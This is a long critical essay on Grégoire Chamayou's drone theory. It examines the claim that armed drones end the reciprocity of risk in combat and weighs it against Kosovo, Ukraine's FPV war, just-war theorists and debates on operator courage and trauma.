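# Grégoire Chamayou on Killing Without Risk and the End of Reciprocity in Combat

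## The claim that drones remove the attacker's risk

Grégoire Chamayou, a philosopher at the CNRS, France's national research centre, is known mostly for his book about armed drones, *Théorie du drone*, published in Paris in 2013. Janet Lloyd's English translation appeared in 2015 as *A Theory of the Drone* in the United States and *Drone Theory* in Britain. Chamayou argues that the drone lets one side kill without putting its own people in any danger. On an old view, soldiers may kill in war because the enemy may kill them too. Chamayou thinks that if only one side can die, this justification no longer applies and the killing is no longer combat. His argument therefore holds only for those drones and wars, if any, in which the attacker really is out of danger.

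Before his book on drones, Chamayou, born in 1976, had written about experiments on human beings and the history of manhunts, as Çona notes in *Drone Theory* (2021), a review of the book's British edition. He took his method for the drone book from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who warned in the 1930s that the worst way to think about war is to start from the ends people pursue in it. She wanted to start from the means and ask what consequences necessarily follow from using them. Chamayou therefore asks what the choice of the drone does to the people who use it and to their relation with the people under it, and spends little time on whether American aims in Pakistan or Yemen were good. In the introduction, which also opens the Spanish edition, *Teoría del dron* (2016), he calls his purpose polemical and says he wants to give arguments to opponents of the policy that the drone serves.

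### The operator and the weapon

Chamayou writes about the hunter-killer drone, a remotely piloted aircraft that both watches and fires, such as the Predator or the Reaper. He opens with a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada on a night in February 2010. A pilot and a sensor operator watch pictures sent by satellite from Afghanistan. A mission coordinator, a safety observer and a team of video analysts follow the same events, and a ground force commander decides whether to strike. In the morning, the pilot and the operator will drive 45 minutes home to the suburbs of Las Vegas.

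A drone carries no crew, but it needs many people on the ground. Jeangène Vilmer, who taught the law of war to French officer cadets, puts the ground staff for four Reapers at about 160 in a hostile review, *An Ideology of the Drone* (2014). Some of them have to launch and repair the aircraft at the airfield it flies from, though a reviewer for Jadaliyya points out that the airfield can be a well-protected base far from any battlefield.

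Armies have long tried to hit from further away than the enemy can hit back. From the bow to the long-range gun, they did this by increasing the distance between the weapon and its target. Chamayou observes that the drone adds a second distance, between the operator and the weapon, so that thousands of kilometres now lie between the finger on the trigger and the barrel. An archer who wants to be safer has to step back from the target and sees it less well, whereas a drone crew can send the weapon closer while staying where it is.

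David Deptula, a US Air Force officer whom Chamayou quotes, described the drone's advantage as projecting power without projecting vulnerability. Chamayou takes this to its limit, writing that for the user of such a weapon it becomes "a priori impossible to die as one kills", in the English wording that Neve Gordon quotes in *Drones and the New Ethics of War* (Common Dreams, 2015). *A priori* here means that the crew's safety is settled before anyone fires. An infantryman who comes home alive survived through luck or skill, and the enemy could have killed him. The people under a Predator have no weapons that can hurt its crew in Nevada.

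The strike in Chamayou's opening scene doesn't fit the claim that drones remove the attacker's risk. The Predator had one missile left, not enough for three vehicles, so two Kiowa helicopters came in to attack first. In the transcript Chamayou prints, the helicopters, which had crews aboard, open fire on the convoy.

Reciprocity of risk exists when each side in a fight can kill the other. Reciprocity of right exists when the law allows each side to kill the other, whatever its real power to do so. For example, a soldier with a rifle and the crew of a bomber high overhead may lawfully try to kill each other, though only the crew has much chance of succeeding. In an asymmetric war, both sides are in danger, but not equally. Unilateral killing is armed violence in which only one side can be harmed. Chamayou argues that the armed drone turns asymmetric war into unilateral killing, which is a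 claim about risk. How this affects the right to kill is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether that right requires both sides to be at risk.

### Kosovo, and safety as a rule

Chamayou treats NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, the nearest thing to a war without risk before the armed drone, as the forerunner of drone warfare. Commanders forbade pilots to fly below 15,000 feet, to keep them out of reach of Serbian air defences. NATO aircraft flew 38,004 sorties in 78 days, and none of their crew members died. Chamayou describes the pilots as practically untouchable. This slightly overstates their safety, because Serbian missile crews shot down two NATO jets, and the pilots could have died, although rescue teams got both out.

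General Wesley Clark, who ran the operation, later said that his main aim had been to avoid losing aircraft. He thought a report that NATO had lost ten planes in two days would have damaged public support more than anything else. The Clinton administration remembered that the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 had been enough to end an intervention.

Flying at 15,000 feet protected NATO's pilots but raised the danger for people on the ground, including the Kosovars for whose sake NATO said it was fighting. NATO officials told Amnesty International that a crew at that height could check that a target matched the one in its briefing, but could not tell whether civilians had since gathered beside it.

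Colonial armies had often fought with little risk to themselves, and Chamayou does not present such safety as new. He argues that at the end of the twentieth century, near-invulnerability changed from an advantage that a powerful army happened to have into a norm that it was supposed to meet. He calls this "the principle of immunity for the imperial combatant", in the English that Jadaliyya quotes. The law of war gives civilians immunity from attack, and he argues that the great powers used this principle to quietly claim a stronger immunity for their own soldiers.

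His evidence for this is uneven. He cites William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who said after Kosovo that its main lesson was that the safety of the troops must come first. This is weak evidence, because almost any defence minister might say the same after almost any war. A 2005 article by Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University who helped to write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and Major General Amos Yadlin is much stronger evidence. Kasher and Yadlin rejected the usual ranking, in which a state's duty to limit losses among its own combatants comes last. They wrote that a combatant is a citizen in uniform, with blood as red as anyone's, so the state should put the lives of its own citizens, including soldiers, ahead of sparing civilians on the other side, even where the collateral harm is very high. Michael Walzer, the American theorist of just war, and Avishai Margalit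 replied that this weakens the distinction between combatants and non-combatants, on which any limit to war depends.

Kasher and Yadlin did turn the preference into a doctrine, and serious critics thought it new and dangerous enough to dispute. It is harder to say how far armies adopted it. The doctrine also doesn't depend on drones, since its ranking would apply just as well to artillery.

### Whether any of this is new

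David Bell, a historian at Princeton, objected that the technology may be new, but the wish to kill enemies from a safe distance is very old, and so is the unease about it. Chamayou accepts the history but asks why it should count as a defence. The colonial wars fulfilled that wish as fully as any, and they are not a reassuring precedent. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, the Anglo-Egyptian force lost 48 men and killed close to 10,000, many of them with Maxim machine guns.

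This reply to Bell works. The geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 7*, agrees that precedent cannot justify anything. But Omdurman also clarifies Chamayou's own distinction between asymmetric and unilateral combat, in a way that may weaken his case. With forty-eight dead on one side and ten thousand on the other, the battle was about as unequal as battles get. It was still asymmetric rather than unilateral, because the men firing the Maxim guns stood on the same plain as the people they shot. If that was a massacre, and it is hard to call it anything else, then unequal risk can be appalling long before it becomes unilateral. It is then unclear how much moral difference the last step, from forty-eight deaths to zero, makes.

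Jeangène Vilmer makes a different objection. He writes that human beings have always used their talent for tools to serve their instinct for self-preservation, from javelins and catapults to submarines and missiles. Chamayou says the drone transformed the ethics of war, but Jeangène Vilmer argues that "the drone is a symptom of this older change".

Chamayou's own dates support a good part of Jeangène Vilmer's objection. In Kosovo the Predator carried no weapons. It filmed targets and marked them with a laser for F-16s. A Predator first hit a test target with a Hellfire missile in February 2001, almost two years after the 15,000-foot rule. If the norm was in place by 1999, the armed drone cannot have created it. Chamayou partly concedes this when he describes the drone as extending earlier tendencies. But a universal instinct for self-preservation doesn't explain why anyone would write down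 that a soldier's safety outranks a foreign civilian's. The objection therefore weakens Chamayou's claim about the weapon but leaves his claim about the norm largely intact.

The remaining issue is the limit itself, the difference between an attacker who almost never dies and one who cannot. Gregory fairly asks people who object to killing from 7,500 miles away at what distance they would find it acceptable. He isn't sure how Chamayou would respond. The best answer is probably that distance doesn't matter, only whether the people under attack have any means of reaching their attacker. But the same test applies to cruise missiles. A ship's crew that fires one at an enemy with no navy or missiles is as safe as a drone crew in Nevada, and Jeangène Vilmer names the Tomahawk cruise missile among the weapons Washington would have used if it had lacked drones. On this answer, the absence of risk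 depends on what each side can do to the other, and using drones is only one way to achieve it.

### Where the enemy has drones too

Chamayou says he takes most of his facts from the United States. The drones he describes flew over Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, against people who had no weapons that could reach the operators in Nevada.

Chamayou knew that this was a special situation. *Theorizing the Drone* (Chamayou, 2015), an extract from the English edition, sets out the weak points of drones. They need control of both the air and the airwaves. Against an enemy with real air defences, most of them would, as Deptula admitted, "start falling from the sky like rain". Iraqi insurgents intercepted Predator video with software that cost 26 dollars, and Hezbollah used pictures from Israeli drones to find and ambush Israeli battalions. Chamayou also expected cheap drones to spread,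 since people were already building them at home for a few hundred dollars. But no crew member dies when a drone crashes. Chamayou assumes throughout the chapter that the crews stay out of reach, so he predicts that a frustrated enemy will attack civilians in the country that sent the drones.

The war in Ukraine casts doubt on that assumption. Its typical drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera, usually straight into the target. La Grande Conversation's *Après l'obus, le drone* (2026) describes one that a workshop can assemble from a 3D-printed frame, standard motors, most of them Chinese, and a salvaged anti-tank charge. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and about five hundred in 2025. Its FPV output rose from around 20,000 a month in 2024 to nearly 200,000 in 2025. Tourret (2025), in a study for the French institute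 Ifri, attributes 60 to 70 per cent of all losses in the war to drone strikes. In the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the most drone-heavy conflict before 2022, drones accounted for about 45 per cent of the armour, vehicles, guns and air-defence batteries destroyed.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both fight with drones, and their pilots work within reach of the enemy, unlike American crews in Nevada. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025), an essay that compares the war with Chamayou's account, places FPV operators "many kilometres behind the frontline". An expert interviewed by Politique Internationale says that Ukrainian short- and medium-range drones can now reach anywhere in occupied Ukraine and up to 100 kilometres into Russia, so a Russian crew ten or twenty kilometres behind the front is well within range. Steering by radio also requires a transmitter, which direction-finding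 equipment can locate. Some crews work even closer to the enemy, and men of Ukraine's 423rd drone battalion have served five days at a stretch at the front.

Armies at war seldom publish how many drone operators have died, so that number is harder to establish. Chamayou wrote that death is impossible for the person who kills by drone, and a crew within the enemy's range is enough to refute that as a general claim about drones, whatever the number of deaths. The number would matter for the weaker claim that drone crews are much safer than other soldiers, which may well be right. Novaya Gazeta Europe describes armies split between infantry, who hold the ground and hide from the air, sometimes for weeks, and operators further back, who hunt the other side's infantry. Risk is unequal within each army, but the two armies still put each other at risk.

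A defender of Chamayou could answer that he was never writing about the FPV. In his history of the drone, he distinguishes it from the flying torpedo and the cruise missile, which are projectiles that can be used only once, whereas a drone carries projectiles and comes back. By that test, an FPV that blows up on its target is a cheap, piloted guided missile. This defence is reasonable, but many drones in Ukraine drop grenades and can fly again, and their operators work near the enemy rather than an ocean away.

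The problem comes from the method, Weil's search for the consequences that a means necessarily brings with it. An operator's safety is not a necessary consequence of using drones. It requires that the crew can fly the drone by satellite from another continent and that the enemy cannot strike that far. Both conditions held for American Predators and Reapers over Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and most of Afghanistan, so Chamayou's description is accurate there for the crews and nearly accurate for the ground staff at the airfields. A Reaper crew in Nevada would lose some of that protection in a war with a state that had long-range missiles, and FPV teams near the Ukrainian front have never had it.

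Jeangène Vilmer anticipated this in 2014, when he counted 87 countries with drones of some kind and wrote that Chamayou's approach made sense only while the Americans alone had armed ones. That goes too far, because a description of American strikes remains true when China starts exporting drones. Chamayou does not appear to have written about Ukraine. Since the drone book he has worked on other subjects, including an edition of texts by the German jurists Carl Schmitt and Hermann Heller, which Herder's publisher's profile, *Grégoire Chamayou*, dates to 2021. His argument about the right to kill therefore has to be judged on the cases he was considering, in which one side flew the drones and the other could not reach their operators.

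## Why mutual danger was thought to permit killing

A soldier who shoots an enemy in battle does something that would be murder almost anywhere else. Chamayou devotes a chapter to the reason for this exception. He thinks the reason no longer holds in campaigns like the American ones in Pakistan and Yemen.

### The tacit pact

He takes his answer from Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the seventeenth century. Pufendorf wanted to explain why former enemies don't hold each other to account for the deaths and losses of a war. His explanation was that they had acted under a tacit agreement, like two duellists who each went to the meeting place to kill or be killed. Nobody ever signed this tacit pact of war. Chamayou calls it a legal fiction, and adds that law rests on such fictions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

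1. Killing is a crime. War is one of the few activities in which the law suspends that rule, and it does so for combatants who respect *jus in bello*, the rules on how war may be fought.
2. The suspension rests on the tacit pact, in which each side agrees not to treat the killing of its soldiers as a crime.
3. Each side accepts this because it expects to use the same licence itself.
4. The pact ignores who was right to go to war, so even an aggressor's soldiers have the licence.
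5. When one side kills with drones flown from another continent, the other side still has a licence to kill its attackers but no means of using it.
6. The right to kill is then mutual only in form, and the reason for exempting the killing from the law of murder fades.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. In a note, Chamayou explains that enemies would agree to such an arrangement because they don't know who will kill whom. He calls it a pact of probabilities. A soldier who may well be the one who shoots has a reason to accept that shooting at him is no crime, but someone who can only be the target gets nothing in return for accepting this.

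The fourth step is the legal equality of combatants, the rule that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties, however just or unjust their cause. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2017) finds it in the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 43 gives combatants "the right to participate directly in hostilities", and the preamble excludes any distinction based on the causes for which the parties fight. Neither passage mentions danger. The pact is a theory of why the law has this rule, and one can accept the rule without accepting that explanation.

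If the theory is correct, combatants can have a mutual right to kill each other only if the risk is also at least partly mutual. Chamayou compares a right that one side can never use to the cockpit of a drone, which a person on the ground could look for but never find.

The argument runs into a difficulty between the fifth step and the sixth. A pact of probabilities should weaken gradually as one side's chances get worse, so at Omdurman the licence to kill would already have been worth very little to the Sudanese army. If the expected benefit matters, a tiny chance hardly differs from none. Chamayou nevertheless draws his line at zero, and he draws on an old dispute about poison to support this.

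### Poison and the duel

In the early seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave two answers to the question of whether an army may poison its enemies. Natural law permitted it, because once someone deserves death the means don't matter. But the common law of nations forbade it, because poison gives its victims no warning and so takes away their freedom to defend themselves. Grotius suspected that kings were behind the ban, since their guards made them safer than other people from open force but they were more exposed to poison. Chamayou agrees that the motive was base, but he is interested in the reason Grotius gave for the ban.

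In 1865, the Belgian jurist François Laurent replied that Grotius should have condemned poison outright. Laurent thought Grotius was wrong to imagine war as a trial in which the loser is guilty and deserves to die. He argued that war is a duel between parties with exactly equal rights, not a judge's punishment of a criminal. He concluded that the chance to defend oneself is a right, that any means of killing that removes it is unlawful, and that war without it degenerates into murder.

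Chamayou sees two models of war in this exchange. If war is punishment, only one side may rightly use violence, and it seems absurd that a condemned man would have a right to fight his executioner. If war is closer to a duel, each side has an equal right to kill, and he thinks modern law follows this second model. In his view, the weaker side can ask only that its enemy not use weapons that rule out in advance every chance of fighting back. Since war is not a sport, it can't demand that both sides have equal weapons.

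This modest demand has little support. Laurent's rule, applied to each killing, would forbid ambushes and the shelling of sleeping camps because they leave the victims no chance, yet the laws of war allow both. Grotius's own guess about the kings also suggests that rulers banned poison for reasons that had little to do with fairness. The demand is more plausible when applied to a whole war, because soldiers who survive one ambush can lay another.

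In a note, Chamayou draws more recent support from Charles Chaumont, a French critic of international law. Chaumont argued in 1974 that the rules of war should leave each party equal chances in combat. He thought it better not to impose a rule that makes victory impossible for one side in advance. He was thinking of guerrillas, who depend on surprise, ambush and sabotage. Chamayou adds that it would have been absurd to require the French Resistance to walk around Paris in uniform in 1943. The reasoning is practical, since fighters have no motive to obey the law if it leaves them no legitimate way to fight.

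But Chaumont's principle gives the weaker side more rights than the stronger, which is hard to reconcile with a pact in which both sides grant each other the same licence. Chamayou notes that supporters of drones also want unequal rights, but in favour of the stronger side. He doesn't explain how the pact could allow one kind of inequality and forbid the other.

### Walzer, Camus and Kahn

After the Kosovo war, Michael Walzer asked whether an army may fight without risk to itself. He found nothing in the just war tradition against killing from a safe distance, provided that soldiers can aim accurately at military targets. But he was still bothered by Albert Camus's idea that one may not kill unless one is prepared to die. He concluded that an army may protect its soldiers. However, he thought NATO's leaders were wrong to announce beforehand that they would send no ground troops whatever happened,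 because this treated some lives as expendable and others not.

Chamayou shares the outrage but thinks Walzer did not take his argument far enough. In Walzer's account, commanders have a duty to reduce the risk to their soldiers, yet it is scandalous if they eliminate it. Read literally, Walzer also objects more to the announcement than to the practice, which leaves open whether NATO could acceptably have done the same thing without announcing it.

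Chamayou then returns to the passage in Camus's *L'Homme révolté* (*The Rebel*), which is about young Russian revolutionaries of the early twentieth century who plotted to kill the tsar's officials, not about war. They thought murder both necessary and inexcusable, and the only answer they could find was that the killer had to die too. Merely risking death was not enough. Chamayou finds Walzer's slip revealing because, he argues, anyone who wants to justify killing outside combat has to turn to theories of assassination. On this view, people who fight wars without risk are like bombers who, unlike Camus's Russians, will act only if they are sure to survive.

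Chamayou is right about Camus, but this barely weakens Walzer's argument, since his principle doesn't depend on the quotation. The principle is also easier to satisfy than the pact, because it requires only that an army be prepared to die. An army that uses drones today meets that requirement if it would send infantry tomorrow if it had to, even though the people under the drones have nobody to shoot at.

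Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, gives a different argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). He argues that soldiers may kill each other in self-defence because each puts the other in danger. The safer an army makes itself, the weaker this justification becomes, until the army may only police its enemies rather than wage war on them.

Kaempf argues in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that soldiers are instruments of their states and didn't decide to go to war, so their guilt cannot justify killing them. The only justification left is that they threaten each other. This also explains why soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians or prisoners, who threaten nobody. Kaempf overstates the case in claiming that international law itself makes mutual risk a condition for killing, since Article 43 does not.

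Self-defence doesn't easily explain why a soldier may lawfully kill a sleeping enemy, who endangers nobody at that moment. The usual answer is to include the defence of other people. Someone who attacks a camp may be in no danger and still be protecting comrades from soldiers who will fight once they wake. But the same reasoning applies to a drone crew in Nevada that fires on fighters who have pinned down a patrol in Afghanistan, because the crew is defending the patrol.

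Chamayou says only that Kahn perhaps didn't need to appeal to self-defence, because the older tradition already had the pact, which gives each side a licence to kill the other. Relying on the pact instead helps Chamayou's argument more than he acknowledges. Under the pact, a drone crew can't justify killing on the grounds that it is protecting someone, because what matters is whether the enemy can use the same licence.

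In *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, Hall applies the idea of an exchange to the drone itself. Hall argues that a human combatant cannot meaningfully give up the right not to be killed to a drone, which cannot be killed and so has nothing equal to give up. An early reviewer objected that drones have no right to life and that nobody needs to explain a drone's right to kill. The reviewer seems right, since the crew does the killing. Chamayou's version avoids this problem because the parties to his pact are people.

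### A just cause instead of shared danger

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks removing risk is a duty. According to his principle of unnecessary risk, it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk if the same good end can be achieved without it. So if a drone can carry out a justified mission as well as a manned aircraft, commanders ought to use the drone.

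Strawser's principle concerns what commanders owe their own people. It doesn't explain why they may kill the enemy, since making an unjustified killing safer for the killer doesn't justify it. Strawser therefore needs a separate account of the right to kill. Like Jeff McMahan, he bases that right on a just cause.

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan considers people whose actions mean that killing them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights. He and Walzer disagree about what puts a soldier in this position. Walzer, as quoted in Open University course material, wrote of the ordinary soldier that "he has allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". For Walzer, being dangerous is enough, so soldiers on both sides are fair targets, a principle known as the moral equality of combatants. In his later book *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan argues that only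 responsibility for an unjustified threat makes someone a legitimate target. A soldier resisting an invasion is justified in threatening the invaders, so they have no right to shoot him. On this view, a drone crew with a just cause may kill from Nevada, and sharing the danger doesn't give an invader the right to kill.

Chamayou calls this logic childish. Each side says it may kill the other because it is good and the other is bad, and the only proof either can offer is to win. He adds in a note that fighters have no incentive to obey the law's rules if it treats them as criminals whatever they do. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, argues similarly that countries and individuals rarely fight without believing they are in the right, so if the just side had wider permissions, everyone would assume that these applied to them and do more damage.

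This is a good reason not to change the law, but McMahan isn't asking for that. Lazar reports that McMahan thinks the law can keep the advantages of treating combatants equally even though the principle that they are morally equal is false. Chamayou insists that the equality he defends is legal, not moral, so the two are closer on the law than Chamayou's mockery suggests.

The reply also creates a problem for Chamayou. If the law should treat both sides alike because each will always believe in its own cause, then legal equality has a basis that requires neither a pact nor shared danger, and drones do not affect that basis. He could answer that this explains why both sides should have an equal licence to kill, but not why there should be a licence at all. That seems a fair answer, but he would have to show that only the pact can explain the licence.

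McMahan's view has a serious problem of its own, which Lazar presents as a dilemma. If a little responsibility for an unjust threat is enough to make someone a legitimate target, then many civilians are targets too, since almost everyone in a modern state contributes something to a war. If more responsibility is required, many soldiers on the unjust side are not legitimate targets either, and their enemies would have to know why each of them joined, which a drone crew may not learn even after watching a man for days.

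Shared danger may matter even on McMahan's terms. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, points out that a soldier with a just cause kills to stop a lethal threat, and that superior technology can shrink the threat until killing is no longer justified. Simpson lists Uwe Steinhoff, Kahn and Jai Galliott among recent defenders of the view that when combat power differs greatly, the stronger side may kill in fewer situations. Galliott's argument concerns *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may go to war. War must be a last resort, and a very powerful state can nearly always try something else first.

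Simpson's point is strongest where the weaker side threatens nobody, because McMahan's theory allows killing in defence of other people. A group that cannot harm a drone crew may still be able to bomb a market.

### The sniper and the drone crew

Suppose a fighter is guarding a road. A sniper hidden 800 metres away shoots him, or a Reaper drone kills him with a missile while its crew sits in Nevada. In either case, he did not know about his attacker and had no chance to defend himself.

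Chamayou doesn't go so far as to require that two individuals be able to kill each other at the moment one of them fires. Under that requirement, the sniper would be as much in the wrong as the drone crew, and so would almost anyone who attacks by surprise. In a note, he calls the sniper the closest comparison to the drone operator, because both combine physical distance with a close view of the target. But the operator is not physically present in the zone of hostilities. The sniper had to get within 800 metres of the road, and the guard's friends may find him before he gets away.

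It therefore seems fairer to count the risk over the whole mission. The sniper passes this test and the drone crew fails it, but so does the crew of a ship firing cruise missiles at a country without a navy. Counting the risk to the whole unit gives stranger results, because the drone crew belongs to a force that also has people launching aircraft from an airfield, perhaps within range of the enemy's rockets. It would be odd if the crew in Nevada lost its right to fire because the ground staff moved to a safer base.

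Kaempf places reciprocity at the "overall strategic level", meaning between the two sides in a war. The pact can be read the same way, since Pufendorf wrote about belligerents and Chamayou imagines someone who accepts that the enemy may kill "me or mine". The guard cannot hit anyone in Nevada, but if he is fighting in Afghanistan, his side can kill other Americans. According to Kaempf, 1,961 US service members had died there by August 2012. On this reading, the pact covers a crew flying drones over Afghanistan just as it covers the sniper.

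When a state fights with drones alone, the guard's side has almost nobody to shoot at. Neil Renic focuses on this case in *Asymmetric Killing* (2020). He calls violence radically asymmetric when one party faces almost no physical risk anywhere in the conflict zone, and he compares sniping and manned bombing with American campaigns that rely only on drones. A reviewer, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, complains that Renic confuses asymmetry with moral wrongness. One-sidedness alone doesn't make a killing wrong. The pact would connect the two, but only for readers who accept it.

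Someone who places reciprocity between whole armies also has to decide how little risk is too little. Kaempf reports that the US military lost only eight people in combat in Afghanistan between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, and treats this as practically riskless. He asks how much asymmetry is permissible but gives no figure. Chamayou avoids this problem by drawing the line at zero risk, but even a campaign fought only with drones may not be free of risk to the attacker. Walzer, in a preface that Hall quotes, observes that air attacks depend on information from the ground and that collecting it "is a dangerous business". Some of the people who collect it are the attacker's own agents, and the enemy can kill them. Local informants are in danger too, but this does less to restore the pact because most of them are civilians, whom the enemy may not kill. An informant who marks a target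 for a strike may lose that protection.

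## Courage, sacrifice and Hegel's view of weapons

Besides the tacit pact about what enemies may do to each other, soldiers have long had a code about what they owe themselves and their own side, a warrior ethos of courage, sacrifice and readiness to die. Chamayou argues in *Teoría del dron* that drones have thrown this code into crisis, because armies now want to honour people for killing while in no danger themselves.

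### Readiness to die

In the old view, readiness to die made a better soldier and also helped to win wars. Chamayou considers it central to what Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called moral force. Chamayou quotes a Russian general, Dragomirov, who thought that killing without getting killed was a fantasy and that getting killed without killing was stupid. Dragomirov believed a soldier had to be ready both to kill and to die, and that a man who expected to die was terrible to face. Mao Zedong turned the same idea into a calculation, in which an army temporarily sacrifices part of its strength to preserve the whole.

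If armies sacrificed soldiers only because they had to, a weapon that harms the enemy without putting its own side at risk removes the reason for the sacrifice. Chamayou concludes that heroism and courage become impossible. He compares the drone's owners to Gyges, the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes the throne. Plato asked whether a man nobody could catch would still act justly, while Chamayou asks how people would have to redefine virtue to keep calling such a man virtuous.

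### Pilots, medals and the meaning of bravery

According to Chamayou, the fiercest criticism of drones came from US Air Force pilots, not from pacifists. He cites a song by Dos Gringos, a duo of F-16 pilots, that celebrates the loss of a Predator drone. He interprets it as an expression of wounded honour and also of wounded masculinity, since "unmanned" can also mean unmanly.

The song is weaker evidence than Chamayou suggests. In the refrain, the singer welcomes "one less slot for me", meaning one fewer drone posting he might be given. Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 9*, adds that the Air Force was by then training more crews for remote operations than for conventional aircraft. He also notes that the line about "clubbing baby seals" mocks the Predator for being unable to fight back. Chamayou accepts that the pilots worried about their jobs, but he thinks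 their prestige as men who took risks mattered more.

In September 2012, the Pentagon was considering medals for drone operators, which raised the question of what bravery they had shown. In February 2013, the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for extraordinary achievements at any distance from the fighting. Members of Congress, airmen and users of military forums protested. The Pentagon began reviewing the medal within a month, and Panetta's successor cancelled it in April.

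Gregory thinks this episode "doesn't quite do the work Chamayou wants it to do", because the Pentagon had said the medal was not for acts of valour. That seems right. Officials were trying to reward operators without calling them brave, and defenders of the old code objected even to this.

Chamayou's better evidence comes from two colonels who had flown drones. Eric Mathewson said that valour, to him, meant doing what is right for the right reasons, not risking one's life. Luther Turner said that flying a drone takes courage, especially when the crew has to take a life and watch it happen live and in colour. Chamayou concludes from the two statements that courage now means doing the dirty work.

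Chamayou is right that Mathewson's definition is empty. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is conscientious, but may have sacrificed nothing. Turner's view is harder to dismiss. Chamayou introduces the colonels as today's Laches and Nicias, after the two generals whom Socrates questions about courage in Plato's *Laches*. Laches first says that a brave man stands firm in the ranks, and Socrates asks for a definition that also covers courage in illness, poverty and politics.

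A defender of military virtue without physical risk could start from there. Courage would then mean facing, for a worthwhile purpose, something one has good reason to fear, and people fear disgrace and guilt as well as death. A sensor operator could need a good deal of courage to insist to an impatient commander that the figures on the screen may be children. I think this defence succeeds in showing that the operator can be courageous. But courage doesn't make the operator a combatant, since firefighters are brave too, and soldiers don't lose the right to kill by being cowards.

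### Whether operators risk their minds

Some defenders of drone crews say operators risk their minds instead of their bodies. Chamayou calls this a purely psychic heroism. The poet Alfred de Vigny described the soldier as both victim and executioner. If nobody can hurt the operator, the operator is only an executioner, unless killing can itself make the operator a victim.

Chamayou also finds the history of this idea distasteful. In 1915, the American pacifist Jane Addams reported a nurse's account of delirious soldiers who kept imagining that they were pulling their bayonets out of men they had killed. Addams used such stories against armies, but Chamayou thinks people now use them to make killing by drone respectable.

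He also doubts that the injuries exist. In August 2008, the Associated Press reported that drone crews suffered the same psychological stresses as soldiers on the battlefield, though none of the five crew members it interviewed said their missions had particularly troubled them. In 2012, Colonel Hernando Ortega, a senior Air Force medical officer, said in a lecture that he could think of only one sensor operator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Crews complained mostly about shift work, boredom and strained family life.

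Gregory reports two sets of figures that complicate this picture:

- Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 drone pilots with 5,526 pilots of manned aircraft between October 2003 and December 2011. The drone pilots had considerably higher crude rates of adjustment, anxiety, depressive and other disorders. After the researchers allowed for age, number of deployments and other factors, the difference was no longer significant.
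- Wayne Chappelle and two colleagues found that 4 per cent of active-duty drone pilots and sensor operators were at high risk of PTSD. Gregory gives no sample size or comparison group for this figure, so it doesn't tell us whether drone crews are worse off than anyone else.

Drone pilots were in no physical danger, yet the study found no clear difference between their rates of illness and those of pilots who flew. This doesn't support the idea that drone pilots suffer more, but it doesn't support Chamayou's claim that talk of their trauma has no empirical basis either. The researchers could not measure each pilot's exposure to violence, so night shifts may explain as much of the illness as killing does. As Gregory notes, people in the armed forces are also reluctant to admit to stress.

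Chamayou argues that this research was unnecessary because the American psychiatric manual's definition of PTSD already excluded drone operators. The definition required exposure to a traumatic event, and nothing threatens an operator's life. But the definition he quotes also covered people who witness someone else's death. He replies that operators do more than witness a death, since they cause it. Operators do cause deaths, but they can also witness them. Gregory adds that the 2013 edition counts repeated exposure through a screen if it is part of a person's work, and that a former operator, Brandon Bryant, was diagnosed with PTSD.

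Chamayou's more useful suggestion draws on the psychologist Rachel MacNair, who studied trauma in people who had themselves been violent, including executioners with nightmares about the last moments of the condemned. He proposes testing her theory on drone crews, who kill without being in danger, so fear of death could not explain their symptoms. Gregory (2014), in *Géographies du drone*, also thinks that crews may suffer more from what they have done than from what they have seen, though he adds that the two are inseparable. But the guilt Ortega described arose especially when something went wrong for American troops on the ground, as in a friendly-fire incident.

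Even a high rate of psychological injury among drone operators would not restore reciprocity of risk. A train driver may be traumatised after hitting someone on the line, but that doesn't mean the two were fighting. Similarly, an operator's nightmares don't give the people under the drone any way to defend themselves.

### Hegel on sacrifice and the secure state

In the passage that Chamayou quotes, Hegel says that true courage means being ready to sacrifice one's life in the service of the state, which takes more than contempt for death. His *Philosophy of Right* makes it a duty to defend the state's independence "at the risk and the sacrifice of property and life". Hristov's *Political and World-historical Courage in Hegel's Philosophy* (2022) describes this courage as the wartime form of the trust between citizens who defend their constitution.

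Courage of this kind binds soldiers to their fellow citizens, and the enemy matters to it only as the source of the danger. Hegel didn't think this courage required fighting at close quarters. He regarded the gun as a fitting modern invention because it made bravery less personal. His account therefore supports Chamayou's claim that sacrifice disappears with the drone, but he says little in it about whether the enemy must have a chance to shoot back.

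Chamayou gives more weight to a puzzle about the state. Thomas Hobbes argued that people obey a government because it protects them. In a war, however, they have to risk their lives to protect the government. Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered that anyone who wants protection must accept some of the risks that come with it. Hegel called this kind of reasoning a miscalculation, because a state that exists only to secure life and property can't secure them by sacrificing them. He concluded that the state must have a higher purpose. In *Roman Courage and Constitution in Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, Hristov finds a related worry in Hegel, that peacetime life based on contracts leaves citizens unable to overcome their fear of death.

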